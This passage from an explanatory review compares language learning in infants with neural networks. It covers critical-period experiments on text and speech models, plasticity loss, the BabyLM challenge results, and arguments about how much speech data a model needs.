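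As expected, a penalty on change preserves old knowledge and obstructs new learning. Because this single cause can produce both effects, an explanation of the human pattern doesn't need separate causes for keeping a first language and struggling with a second. The researchers didn't compare the models' grammar with that of human late learners, so the experiment doesn't show that the trade-off is as steep in people as in the models.

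The size of λ also can't be used to infer how much plasticity a brain would have to lose. Benymon and colleagues also set λ to 20, but in a model with only seven million parameters and about 2,500 training sentences per language. The penalty reduced the movement of the important parameters by only about 6 percent and left the model's internal description of sentences practically unchanged. They trained one model per condition, so the study provides little evidence about languages. But it illustrates that a given λ has no fixed effect, because the strength of the penalty also depends on the size of the Fisher values.

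### Speech models that change language

Infants get worse at telling foreign speech sounds apart before they know any grammar, so speech models are a closer comparison than text models. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* reports tests for critical periods in HuBERT, a speech model. Yurie Koga and colleagues trained it on recordings of parents talking to small children at home, with 106.5 hours per language for English and Japanese and 81.6 hours per language for English and French. An average American infant hears that much speech in about a month, though the models went through the recordings many times.

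The researchers saved each first-language model at ten points, from 5,000 updates to 120,000. They trained a copy from each point for another 120,000 updates on the second language, either alone or mixed with the first. They tested all the models on English sounds with an ABX test.

HuBERT models that started English later did better than those that started earlier, or about equally well, whether their first language was French or Japanese. If HuBERT had a critical period for a second language, the later starters should have done worse. None of the models matched one trained only on English, so learning another language first did hurt performance. But the drop was largest after the shortest training on the first language, whereas entrenchment should make it larger after longer training.

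These results call for caution because a model that started English late had also had more training in total, so the comparison mixes the effect of starting late with that of extra practice. HuBERT's training labels are also a problem, because the English ones came from the model as it stood at the switch. A model that had barely begun to learn Japanese would have supplied poor labels for English, so its disadvantage could come entirely from the labels rather than from its age.

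Longer training on the first language didn't make it more secure either. Models with little English before the switch got better at English sounds while training on French or Japanese, presumably because they were still learning about speech in general. Models with a lot of English before the switch got worse, and those with the most tended to lose the most. Mixing some English into the later training prevented the loss. This pattern may be partly because a model that has learned little has little to lose, but in people, longer exposure to a first language seems to protect it more.

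An earlier experiment with lip-reading networks had the opposite result for a second language. Saraswat, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Perception Point*, trained networks to recognise mouth shapes in silent video of English and Mandarin. Some networks switched to the second language just after an early surge in accuracy, and others only after they had stopped improving on the first. The networks that switched later were about 6 points less accurate on mouth shapes that both languages use, and 11 to 13 points less accurate on those that only one uses.

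Saraswat and colleagues call the early surge the critical period, but nearly every learner improves fastest near the start, so a surge alone is not evidence of one. The drop after a late change is more relevant because it shows that training on a first language can make a network worse at learning a second. The contrast with HuBERT suggests that the outcome depends on the task and the training method, not just on which language came first.

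### Simulated adoptees

Plantinga and colleagues tested whether a forgotten language leaves a trace in a network, as it does in people adopted abroad. They used speech recognisers, which learn to turn recordings into text using transcripts that infants don't have. They trained each recogniser on two languages chosen from English, French and German, with about 1,000 hours of volunteers' recordings in each. In most experiments, they switched languages after 8,400 updates, or about five passes through the recordings. By then, recognisers that started with French got roughly a third of French words wrong, and those that started with German got about one German word in seven wrong.

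The learning rate rose during a warm-up of 12,000 updates and then stayed constant. If the warm-up began with the first language, the rate was still rising when the language changed, so the networks were becoming more plastic. Any lasting effect of the first language must therefore have come from learning.

A speech recogniser trained on German and then on French lost its ability to transcribe German within about 4,000 updates of the switch. Its representation of German speech was then hardly more useful for transcription than scrambled input. It reached 80 percent accuracy on French in 30 percent fewer updates than a recogniser trained from scratch. After the same total number of updates, its French accuracy was 93.6 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for a recogniser trained only on French.

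To look for traces of German, the researchers played 500 German recordings to each recogniser and measured how similar its internal descriptions of each pair were. They then checked whether different recognisers treated the same recordings as similar. The recogniser that had first learned German remained slightly more like a German recogniser than one trained only on French was. The resemblance levelled off instead of disappearing, and it was confined to the lowest four of the twelve layers that process the sound. Those layers respond to acoustic detail and come before the ones that best distinguish phonemes.

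Much of this resemblance was not specific to German, because recognisers switched from English to French showed nearly as much of it. The result was clearer when the researchers then trained the recognisers on German. The former German learners reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer updates than those trained only on French, and in 12.8 percent fewer than those that had started with English. Human adoptees also have an advantage in relearning.

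The researchers then swapped groups of layers between former German learners and recognisers trained only on French. Swapping the lowest layers reduced the relearning advantage most, which is evidence that the advantage came from the trace of German in those layers. According to the paper's abstract, the advantage disappeared after this swap, but in the results section the researchers report only that the gap was smallest.

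On average, the trace was strongest when the change came after 5,000 to 6,700 updates and slightly weaker at 8,400, so a longer first exposure did not steadily strengthen it. At about 1,700 updates per pass through the data, the peak corresponds to 3,000 to 4,000 hours of audio, including repeats. A baby adopted at four months has heard only a few hundred hours, so the simulation is closer to a child who leaves at three or four years old. It doesn't show that a few months of speech would be enough to leave a trace.

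### Why the experiments need not conflict

Plantinga and colleagues conclude that learning alone can produce critical period effects, while the text and HuBERT experiments found none. The experiments tested the first language in different ways, so these conclusions may not conflict.

| Test of the first language after the switch | Network | Would it reveal a hidden trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of sentences, with no retraining | GPT-2 and RoBERTa | Only a strong one |
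| ABX test, with no retraining | HuBERT | Only if it changed which sound was nearer |
| Accuracy of transcription | Speech recogniser | No, accuracy fell to the level of guessing |
| Similarity of internal descriptions | Speech recogniser | Yes |
| Number of updates needed to relearn | Speech recogniser | Yes |

When tested without retraining, the networks had forgotten the old language. Traces of it appeared only when researchers looked inside a network or trained it on that language again, and neither Constantinescu and colleagues nor Koga and colleagues did this. The text models may also have kept a trace. Their English scores fell less on a set of question-answering and classification tasks, which involve some further training on English, than on the grammar test. Constantinescu and colleagues think this extra training explains the smaller fall. Faster relearning could have contributed,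 but so could general knowledge carried over from German or Finnish.

The models in the speech experiments did not lose their ability to learn a second language in the way that people seem to. The recognisers learned French fully after German, and HuBERT learned English no worse after long training on Japanese than after short training. Plantinga and colleagues therefore reproduced the lasting trace found in adoptees, but not the difficulty that Japanese adults have with r and l.

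### Very long training

Networks can become worse at learning new things if training goes on long enough, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained text models of eight sizes on five billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how fast its loss fell. At each change of language, they reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that uses a record of recent corrections to decide how far to move each parameter, so any slowdown in learning Vietnamese had to come from the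 parameters and not from an outdated record.

Learning other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese but later hindered them. The two smallest models, with 5 and 12 million parameters, got worse from the second cycle onwards. A model with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh cycle, and the largest, with 314 million, began to decline even later. The delay grew more slowly than the size of the model, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues doubt that size alone can prevent the decline. They also found the decline when they mixed the languages throughout training.

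This is the closest thing in a network to a window for new languages that closes through learning, but it involves far more text than a child encounters. One cycle is 40 billion tokens, or very roughly 23 billion words, which is about a hundred times what a 12-year-old has heard and read by the high estimate. After that much text, even the smallest model was still at its best at learning Vietnamese. An infant's perception of consonants narrows after about ten million words at most, so this kind of decline is unlikely to explain that narrowing.

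How abruptly an experiment changes the input also matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most research on loss of plasticity switches abruptly between tasks, and reports that gradual transitions greatly reduce this loss. An adoptee's change of language is abrupt, but most children who learn a second language continue to hear their first.

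Long training can also make old knowledge more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied copies of OLMo-1B, an openly available model with about a billion parameters, that its developers had saved during initial training. The researchers gave these copies the same further training to follow instructions. Before this extra training, the copy that had processed 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy that had processed 2.3 trillion, but afterward it scored over 2 percent worse on several standard tests.

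They traced the problem to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their parameters. When they added random noise to the parameters of smaller models they had trained themselves, the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Training on a new task also changes the parameters, so it too did more damage to models that had trained longer. A lower learning rate limited the damage but could leave the model worse at the new task. OLMo models with seven billion parameters showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so the decline may start later in larger models.

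According to the entrenchment account, long practice makes old knowledge resist change. Springer and colleagues found almost the opposite, that long practice made old knowledge easier to damage. This fits the HuBERT result, in which the models trained on the most English tended to lose the most. Networks do become harder to adapt after long training, but the reason doesn't support the idea that a first language becomes steadily more secure.

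### A memory that grows

Critical periods could also arise because something other than plasticity changes with age. In 1990, Elissa Newport proposed a maturational explanation in which children learn language well because their memory is limited, and learn it less well as their memory improves. A child who retains only a few words at a time has to find the small regular patterns, while an adult takes in longer stretches and may miss them.

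*Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition* (Mita, Yoshida and Oseki, 2025) applies this idea to a small version of GPT-2. When the model predicts a word, it weights each earlier word by how relevant it seems. The researchers subtracted a penalty that grew with distance, so early in training the nearest words counted most. After each pass through the text, they multiplied the penalty by 0.6. By the tenth pass, it was about one percent of its original size, and the model could use distant words almost without restriction.

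The models were trained on five million words of speech to young children and tested on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where guessing would score 50 percent. The model with growing memory scored 62.2 percent, the one with a fixed limit 56.8 percent, and the one with no limit 56.5 percent. When trained on text from Wikipedia, the model with growing memory scored 59.1 percent and the one with no limit 54.7 percent, so the benefit didn't depend on the simple language that adults use with children.

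Results varied widely around the average, depending on the type of sentence. On sentences that test the form of pronouns, such as *he* and *him*, the score rose from 70.8 to 95.2 percent. On sentences that leave out a repeated word, it fell from 73.3 to 43.1 percent, which is worse than guessing. On agreement between subject and verb, every model stayed at about 50 percent. Memory that grew at a constant rate produced a score of 61.6 percent, nearly as high as with the growth curve meant to imitate children, so the exact timetable mattered little.

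Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, found that limited memory can help models learn language even when it doesn't grow during training. Their models' memory for earlier words faded with distance in the same way throughout training. Fading alone made the models slightly worse, and it helped only when they also kept the last three to seven words perfectly. Thamma and Heilbron add that the gains Mita and colleagues report appear mainly late in training, when the memory limit has largely gone.

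These experiments support the idea that a limited memory can help a learner with little data. They don't test for a critical period, because neither study included a model that started late with a full-sized memory and then trained on the same amount of text. The timing also doesn't fit speech sounds, because Mita and colleagues base their curve on memory growth from about age two to fifteen, after infants' perception of consonants has narrowed.

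### From networks back to infants

Constantinescu and colleagues set out two strong claims that experiments on networks could refute. The first is that critical period effects require innate constraints, and the second is that they are an unavoidable result of successful learning. Their models showed no such effects, which refutes the second claim if a score of about 75 percent on the grammar test counts as learning a language well. For comparison, people agree with the test's answers 89 percent of the time.

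The conclusion that the human window must be innate is much harder to justify, because it assumes that people without a biological timetable would behave as the networks do. Catastrophic forgetting is a good reason to doubt this. A standard network stores every language in the same parameters and has nothing to protect old knowledge when the input changes. Brains may replay old memories during sleep and may keep languages partly separate. Through experience alone, a learner with such protection might retain its first language and learn a second one less well as a result. Constantinescu and colleagues call their own evidence for innate mechanisms weak.

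Their method may also have reopened a critical period that it was meant to detect. They reset the learning rate at the start of the second language, as developers usually do. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can restore much of a network's early ability to learn. The reset can't fully explain their results, though, because the simulated adoptees learned French fully with a learning rate that never fell.

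Even the experiment with the penalty models maturation less clearly than it first appears to. The researchers turned the penalty on at a fixed moment, as a biological clock might. But the values of Fᵢ come from what the model learned in its first language, so experience determines which parameters resist change. A supporter of entrenchment could use the same formula. Lowering the learning rate equally for all parameters would better represent a purely biological loss of plasticity, and comparing the two methods would show whether it matters which parameters become rigid.

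Plantinga and colleagues use their adoptees to argue the opposite. They say that since a network whose plasticity never declines can keep traces of a lost language, experience should be the default explanation, and anyone who proposes a biological window should show what maturation adds. This argument is sound for the traces themselves, so the survival of early Korean or Chinese in adoptees is not by itself evidence of a biological window.

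The argument doesn't extend to the difficulty of learning new sounds. To support entrenchment there, training on a first language would have to make a network learn a second one worse, and longer training on the first would have to make the effect larger. The lip-reading networks come closest to this, and the speech models don't show it. HuBERT's score averages over many English contrasts, most of which Japanese listeners would find easy, so it might not reveal a lasting problem with r and l. That contrast still needs a separate test, for which Koga and colleagues' Japanese models would be well suited.

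People born deaf who first hear speech as adults remain the hardest case for entrenchment to explain. In the picture experiments, a period of noise did less harm than a period of misleading input, which suggests that a network without useful early experience should be fairly easy to train later. Similarly, Poli and colleagues found that early training on natural sounds made no major long-term difference to their speech model. But people who hear no speech in their early years are affected far more severely. Constantinescu and colleagues did not study late first languages, because simulating one would require training a model on something other than language first.

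## What language models learn from a child's number of words

A speech model can learn a good deal about the sounds of a language from as much speech as an infant hears. Most text models are trained on trillions of words, so to find out what one could learn from the number of words a child hears, researchers have to train new models on much less text. Many have done so for BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023.

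### The BabyLM challenge

Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. An average American infant hears about 11 million words a year, so 100 million words is a little over nine years of listening. Entrants may choose their own text, but the organisers also supply a collection. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes this collection, in which about 28 million of the 100 million words are transcribed talk with children. The rest comes from film subtitles, conversations between adults, children's stories and a simplified version of Wikipedia. The last two are written language and make up roughly 40 percent of the collection.

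Since 2025, the organisers have limited each model to about ten passes through its text. They added this limit because models that trained for longer had done better in 2024, which favoured teams with more computing power. They also thought it implausible that a child goes over every sentence hundreds of times.

The main grammar test is BLiMP, which Constantinescu and colleagues used. It has 67,000 pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

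*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collects the best scores from the first three rounds. For the 2026 round, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) reports results with 100 million words, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the leading entries with 10 million words as of September.

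| Learner | Words of text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, the organisers' simple baseline (2026) | 10 million | 65.2% |
| Best of ten leading entries (2026) | 10 million | 73.1% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-2 baseline (2026) | 100 million | 74.7% |
| Best model from Brasoveanu and colleagues (2026) | 100 million | 80.6% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | about 89% |
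| Majority vote of the same adults | | 96% |

GPT-BERT leads the 2026 entries partly because of the rules. The 2024 rules did not limit passes through the training text, and GPT-BERT's makers drew two-thirds of that text from educational web pages and material written by another language model.

The best models come close to individual adults on BLiMP, and larger models have little advantage. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that some models trained on 100 million words were comparable on BLiMP to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. So there is little data gap left to explain for the grammar that BLiMP tests. The small models scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tasks that involve understanding short texts.

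These models do much worse on tests of meaning and everyday knowledge. The table gives scores after training on 100 million words for the GPT-2 baseline and for the model from Brasoveanu and colleagues with the best overall rank.

| Test | Task | Guessing | GPT-2 | Brasoveanu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS | Apply what is true of a category to a newly named member of it | 50% | 55.9% | 59.2% |
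| Entity tracking | Work out what is in a box after things have been moved | 20% | 16.9% | 20.9% |
| EWoK | Judge which statement fits a described situation | 50% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| GlobalPIQA | Choose the sensible way to do something physical | 37.5% | 36.6% | 36.2% |

The 59.5 percent on EWoK was the highest score in the Strict track at the time. Both models did no better than guessing on physical common sense after training on more words than most eight-year-olds have heard. Entity tracking scores are erratic. Brasoveanu and colleagues trained one model three times from different random starting values, and it scored about 20.8 percent twice and 33.6 percent once.

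### Harder grammar

BLiMP mostly tests constructions that occur in any large sample of text. Debates about how children learn grammar often concern rarer ones. English speakers turn *The dog that is barking has eaten* into a question by moving *has* to the front. A learner who had encountered only short sentences might instead move the first auxiliary verb, producing *Is the dog that barking has eaten?* Children rarely hear questions that would show which rule is correct, yet they learn the correct one.

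Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 65 percent on a test of such constructions after training on 10 million words. It barely beat guessing on the part about forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. The researchers cite evidence that children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Other models, trained on 9.6 million words of talk with children, hardly beat guessing on sentences such as *Which letter did you burn without opening?*, where the question phrase is the object of both verbs.

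Bazin and colleagues conclude from this that language models have not yet shown that a learner without built-in grammatical knowledge can learn syntax from a child's input. They add that the failures don't show it to be impossible. That is a fair reading, and the second point matters because the question-forming scores come from GPT-2, one of the weaker learners on BLiMP. Nobody in their survey gave the same test to GPT-BERT.

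They also object to calling the training realistic. Ten passes through 100 million words give a model far more practice than a child gets from hearing each sentence once. Researchers also disagree on how much of the text should be speech. In the 10-million-word track, the 2025 winner on language tasks used no talk with children.

### Other languages

*BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) collected child-appropriate text in 45 languages and trained a small model on each. Nine languages had the equivalent of 100 million English words, fifteen had 10 million and the other 21 had one million. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, most models in the 100-million-word group scored above 80 percent, including 94.1 percent for French and 90.5 percent for Dutch. In the one-million-word group, the Russian model scored 58.5 percent and the Czech model 59.0 percent. On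 most tests of knowledge and reasoning, models in all three groups scored close to chance.

Jumelet and colleagues also trained one model on all the languages together and compared it with a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba, which was trained on vastly more text. On verb agreement, Qwen3 did better in most languages, but the BabyBabelLM model did better in eight. On reading comprehension questions about a short passage, Qwen3 did much better in every language, and the BabyBabelLM model scored no better than guessing.

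A French model has since scored 85.97 percent on a grammar test for Quebec French, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The paper compares this with 80.75 percent on BLiMP, the best English score on the competition's leaderboard in May 2026, which came from the Strict track. But the two tests contain different sentences, so the comparison doesn't show that the French model learned its language better than the English model did.

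### Models trained on twenty families

BabyLM text is a mixture that no single child hears. Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking American families whose children wore head-mounted cameras at some point between the ages of 6 and 36 months. The largest family supplied about 725,000 tokens and the smallest about a thousand. Together, the 20 families supplied 2.8 million tokens, no more than an average American infant hears in about three months.

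They kept only test items whose words all occurred in the transcripts, so that a model would not fail just because it had never seen a word. Their grammar test, Zorro, resembles BLiMP but uses words common in talk with children. The scores below are for their larger GPT-2 model.

| Training text | Tokens | Grammar (Zorro) | Category properties (COMPS) | World knowledge (EWoK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
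| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| The largest family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| A sample from all 20 families | 734,000 | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Everything from all 20 families | 2.84 million | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

Grammar scores rose with the amount of text, but mixing families without adding text did not help this model. Scores for world knowledge did not improve. A fourth test compares the model's measure of how similar words are in meaning with people's judgments. The correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.15, so the model had learned a little about word meanings.

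Models trained on transcripts from different families also differed by several points when the amounts of text were similar. To find out why, Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of the transcripts and linked better scores to varied sentence patterns and predictable word pairs, among other things. With only 25 sets of training text, some of the 175 features will correlate with the scores by chance. Several of the features most strongly linked to the scores, such as the number of words the child spoke, also increase with the amount of text.

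They then tried to predict the age at which children learn each word from how well the models predicted that word. None of these predictions was more accurate than one based only on how often the word occurs.

### Whether children get better text

One explanation of the data gap is that parents' talk is unusually good teaching material. It is repetitive, uses short sentences, and becomes more complex as the child grows. In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues found that models trained on talk with children could learn more grammar than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

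Later tests have not consistently confirmed this. In 2024 Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank found that talk with children alone was less useful training text than the BabyLM mixture. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues compared talk with children to Wikipedia text in English, French and German, using two kinds of model and three grammar tests, and got inconsistent results (*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, 2025). Bazin and colleagues reported that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either kind of text scored the same on BLiMP.

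Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that language models and children learn differently, since a good model of a child should benefit from the kind of input children get. The inference is weak, because children may not need speech addressed to them either. In some societies adults rarely talk to infants, and the children still learn to speak.

The choice of text can also strongly affect which skills a model learns. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares models trained on 10 million words of BabyLM text with models trained on the same amount of text from the encyclopedia *Britannica*. In two runs, the BabyLM models did 7.1 and 8.2 points better on BLiMP, a grammar test, but 22 and 17 points worse on entity tracking. Text that is good for learning grammar may therefore be poor for learning to follow what happens to things.

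A rough conversion shows how much text such a gain is worth. On the 2026 leaderboard, GPT-2's BLiMP score rises by 9.5 points when its text increases tenfold, from 10 to 100 million words. If every tenfold increase added the same number of points, then

equivalent increase in text = 10^(gain in points ÷ 9.5).

A gain of 7.1 to 8.2 points would then match the gain from training on about six or seven times as much text. This overstates what better data could do for large models, because developers don't train them on encyclopedias alone. The conversion also can't hold near the top of the scale, where scores have little room to rise.

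Text written by language models is often better for training other models than real conversation is. Feng and colleagues found that scores on all four of their tests, including world knowledge, rose steadily as they increased the amount of simple dialogue written by GPT-4 from 10 million to 200 million words. Scores generally rose less steeply with the families' transcripts, perhaps because the artificial dialogues cover more topics. But the transcripts stopped at 2.8 million tokens, so the difference may come from the amount of text rather than its kind.

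Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, had a language model summarise the English BabyLM text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. The new text, a larger network and a vocabulary of single characters together raised their score by 11 points, and they ranked first in the multilingual track when they entered. This is useful engineering, but it can't explain how children learn language from so few words, because the model that wrote the text had learned from far more.

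### Sight and the other senses

A child hears *ball* while looking at a ball, whereas a text model is trained on the word only in the context of other words. If that is why models need so much text, adding pictures to their training should reduce the amount they need.

The organisers of the BabyLM competition offered a collection of 100 million words, half of which came with 2.9 million pictures. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in the picture track ever beat the organisers' own models. In 2025, the better of those models scored an average of 55.8 on the language tasks, compared with 55.4 for GPT-2 trained on text alone and 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. In this comparison, pictures made almost no difference to how much text a model needed.

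It is not a strong test of how sight affects a child's language learning. Entrants had to use picture descriptions from a network that someone else had trained, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that this may have limited the models. Captions for web photographs also differ from what parents say to their children, and most of the language tests do not involve anything visible.

Sight helps models learn the meanings of concrete words. Khorrami and Räsänen's model, described earlier, learned words at about an infant's pace from photographs with realistic spoken captions. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child and about 37,500 transcribed utterances. Given a word and four video frames, the network picked the right frame 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. OpenAI's CLIP, trained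 on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 67 percent.

The network scored nearly as high with about a ten-thousandth as many word-picture pairs, but on a narrow skill. The frames came from the same child's recordings, so the network had often seen that same ball, and it did much worse with pictures of objects on a plain background. The result shows that a child's input is enough to start linking nouns to things, but it doesn't suggest that sight would reduce the amount of text a model needs to learn grammar.

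### Conversation and the child's own choices

Children also converse with the people around them. American infants learned Mandarin consonants from a live speaker but not from recordings, so interaction might help children learn more from each word.

The 2025 BabyLM round tested a version of this idea. The organisers built a student model, similar to GPT-2, that continued passages from their opening text. A larger Llama model, the teacher, corrected each continuation for grammar, coherence and relevance, and the organisers trained the student to favour the corrected version over its own. After 20 rounds of this training, the student averaged 54.1 on the language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of GPT-2 without a teacher. It did somewhat better on tests of similarity to human behaviour, such as whether the words to which it assigns low probability are those that slow readers down.

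The winning entry in this track, which averaged 54.4, had a teacher that scored the student's stories for readability, coherence and creativity. No entry with a teacher beat the best entries that learned only by reading, so these results are no evidence that feedback reduces the amount of text needed. But getting this kind of feedback is more like having homework marked than talking with a parent, who can name whatever the child is looking at and respond to what the child wants.

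Interaction may matter more for learning to use language than for learning grammar. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), as described by Charpentier and colleagues, tested whether models could detect when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children. Training on more text helped, but nobody has shown that conversation would help more.

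Children choose some of their input too, by pointing, asking and looking away when they are bored. A few entries used the model's predictions to guide its training. One used them to order the text and scored 50.3 on the language tasks with 10 million words, below all the GPT-BERT baselines. Another, AMLM, hid the words the model predicted least accurately, so that it trained on those most. It scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline. GPT-2 gains 6.3 points on these tasks from ten times as much text, so a gain of one point corresponds to about 1.4 times as much text. Both models were limited to the text already in their collections, whereas a child can hear new sentences by asking what something is called.

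### A better learning method

The competition's strongest evidence supports the last explanation, that standard models learn inefficiently. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains in the first round came from new network designs, new training tasks, careful preparation of the text and better settings. Putting easy text before hard text, as a parent might, has seldom helped, though it has been very popular.

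The training task seems to matter most for grammar. Models that fill in hidden words usually beat models that predict the next one. One likely reason is that each pass hides different words, so a repeated sentence still gives the model new words to predict. GPT-BERT is trained on both tasks. In the first round, ELC-BERT, which fills in hidden words, scored 80 percent on BLiMP with 10 million words, more than GPT-2 scores with 100 million. On that test, using a better method helped more than using ten times as much text, although the first round did not limit the number of passes through the text.

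The gains are smaller under the present limit. The best of the ten leading Strict-Small entries beat GPT-2 by 7.9 points in 2026, equivalent to training on about seven times as much text by the conversion above. Brasoveanu and colleagues dedicated part of their network to representing how words relate to each other, separately from what each word means. This raised the best BLiMP score by 2.5 points, equivalent to training on a little less than twice as much text.

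Yang and colleagues left the research to an AI system, Qiushi Engine, which devised and tested its own methods. It shortened passages to make room for more of them, and hid more of the nearby clues to a missing word so that the model it was training had to use earlier text. If a text states that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model can often predict the next words without using that information, and so never learns to use it. The system's final model had the highest overall average in the Strict-Small track on 8 September 2026. Even so, the leading entries scored only 17 to 29 percent on entity tracking, the task of following such changes.

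These methods don't have to resemble a child's. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first round that models can learn robust facts about language from a human amount of text, but not yet by means plausible for a human mind. For example, a child can't hear the end of a sentence before guessing a word in the middle.

Some general abilities still need much more text. Large models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, but Charpentier and colleagues cite research that found the circuits for this only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even 2.5 billion tokens is between 1.4 and 1.9 billion words, depending on the tokenizer. That is roughly 65 to 85 times what an average American child has heard by the age of two, when many children can learn a new word from a few uses. BabyLM models can't reliably learn from a few examples in the prompt, so the organisers have to train them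 further for some of the tests.

No method can extract facts from a text that doesn't contain them. A large model's trillions of words include chemistry, case law and the populations of towns, so much of that text supplies knowledge that 12-year-olds don't have. A fair comparison would cover only everyday knowledge, such as what happens to a glass that falls on a stone floor. Children can learn this by dropping things, and people seldom state it.

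## Whether the infant record tells us how much data a model needs

Researchers often hold infants up as a standard for speech models. Luthra, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SpidR-Adapt*, contrast infants, who learn the basic sounds of a language from a few hundred hours of speech, with models that need thousands. This overstates the gap, because the basic HuBERT used only 960 hours, though it went through them hundreds of times. Comparisons of this kind suggest a sufficiency argument, about how much speech is enough:

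1. Infants perceive speech sounds much as native listeners do by about their first birthday.
2. By then they have heard about a thousand hours of speech or less.
3. Nothing else that infants bring to the task does the work of data.
4. A model's task is the same as an infant's.
5. Therefore about a thousand hours of speech is enough for a model.

They also suggest a timing argument, about when the speech should come:

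1. Early input counts most for infants.
2. The same is true of learning systems in general.
3. Therefore a model needs its target language early in training.

Even if the premises about age and hours are true, the sufficiency argument applies only to a model that learns as well as an infant does. The premise that infants bring nothing else must therefore cover how they learn as well as any knowledge they start with.

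### What a one-year-old has learned, and from how much

A one-year-old's speech perception is not yet fully native-like. In Kuhl's experiment, American infants of 10 to 12 months scored about 74 percent at telling apart English r and l, which adult English speakers almost never confuse. In 2018 Bob McMurray and colleagues found that young people kept getting better between the ages of 7 and 18 at sorting consonants such as b and p.

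Laboratory tests may also overstate what infants can do. In their 2024 study of the abilities infants start with, Poli and colleagues describe the psychologist Susan Nittrouer's objection that some babies excluded from the results for fussing may be fussing because they can't hear the difference between the sounds. Infants in Nittrouer's own tests scored lower than usual, though other researchers disputed her conclusions.

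The argument requires only that infants have clearly specialised in their own language by their first birthday, not that they have full native-like perception. But it then supports only a weaker conclusion, that a thousand hours is enough for a model to specialise in a language. Several speech models have already done so with less.

The estimate of a thousand hours is better supported. An average American infant hears nearly 1,200 hours of speech in the first year, and infants in quieter homes hear far less. Poli and colleagues cite estimates from 60 to 1,000 hours, the lowest from a community in Bolivia where adults seldom address infants. An error of a factor of two or three hardly matters in a comparison with a model trained on 60,000 hours. Infants may also need only part of what they hear, so the total is an upper limit on their needs.

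### What evolution supplies

One objection to the premise that nothing else substitutes for data is that infants inherit a brain shaped by evolution. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. For example, colts walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

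Zador describes two nested loops, an inner one in which an animal learns during its lifetime and an outer one in which natural selection favours animals whose brains were better prepared. Over hundreds of millions of years, the outer loop builds regularities of the world into those brains. Training an artificial network has to stand in for both loops, so comparing its training data with one childhood leaves out evolution's contribution, which is the larger of the two.

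One reply is that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. Zador compares its capacity with the amount of information in the brain's wiring:

- **The genome** has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the total is 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Zador rounds this up to one gigabyte.
- **The wiring** consists of about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

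The list would need about 600,000 times as much space as the genome has. Zador gives a shortfall of at least six orders of magnitude, slightly more than these figures imply. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain, such as which types of cell connect to which, because it can't specify each connection.

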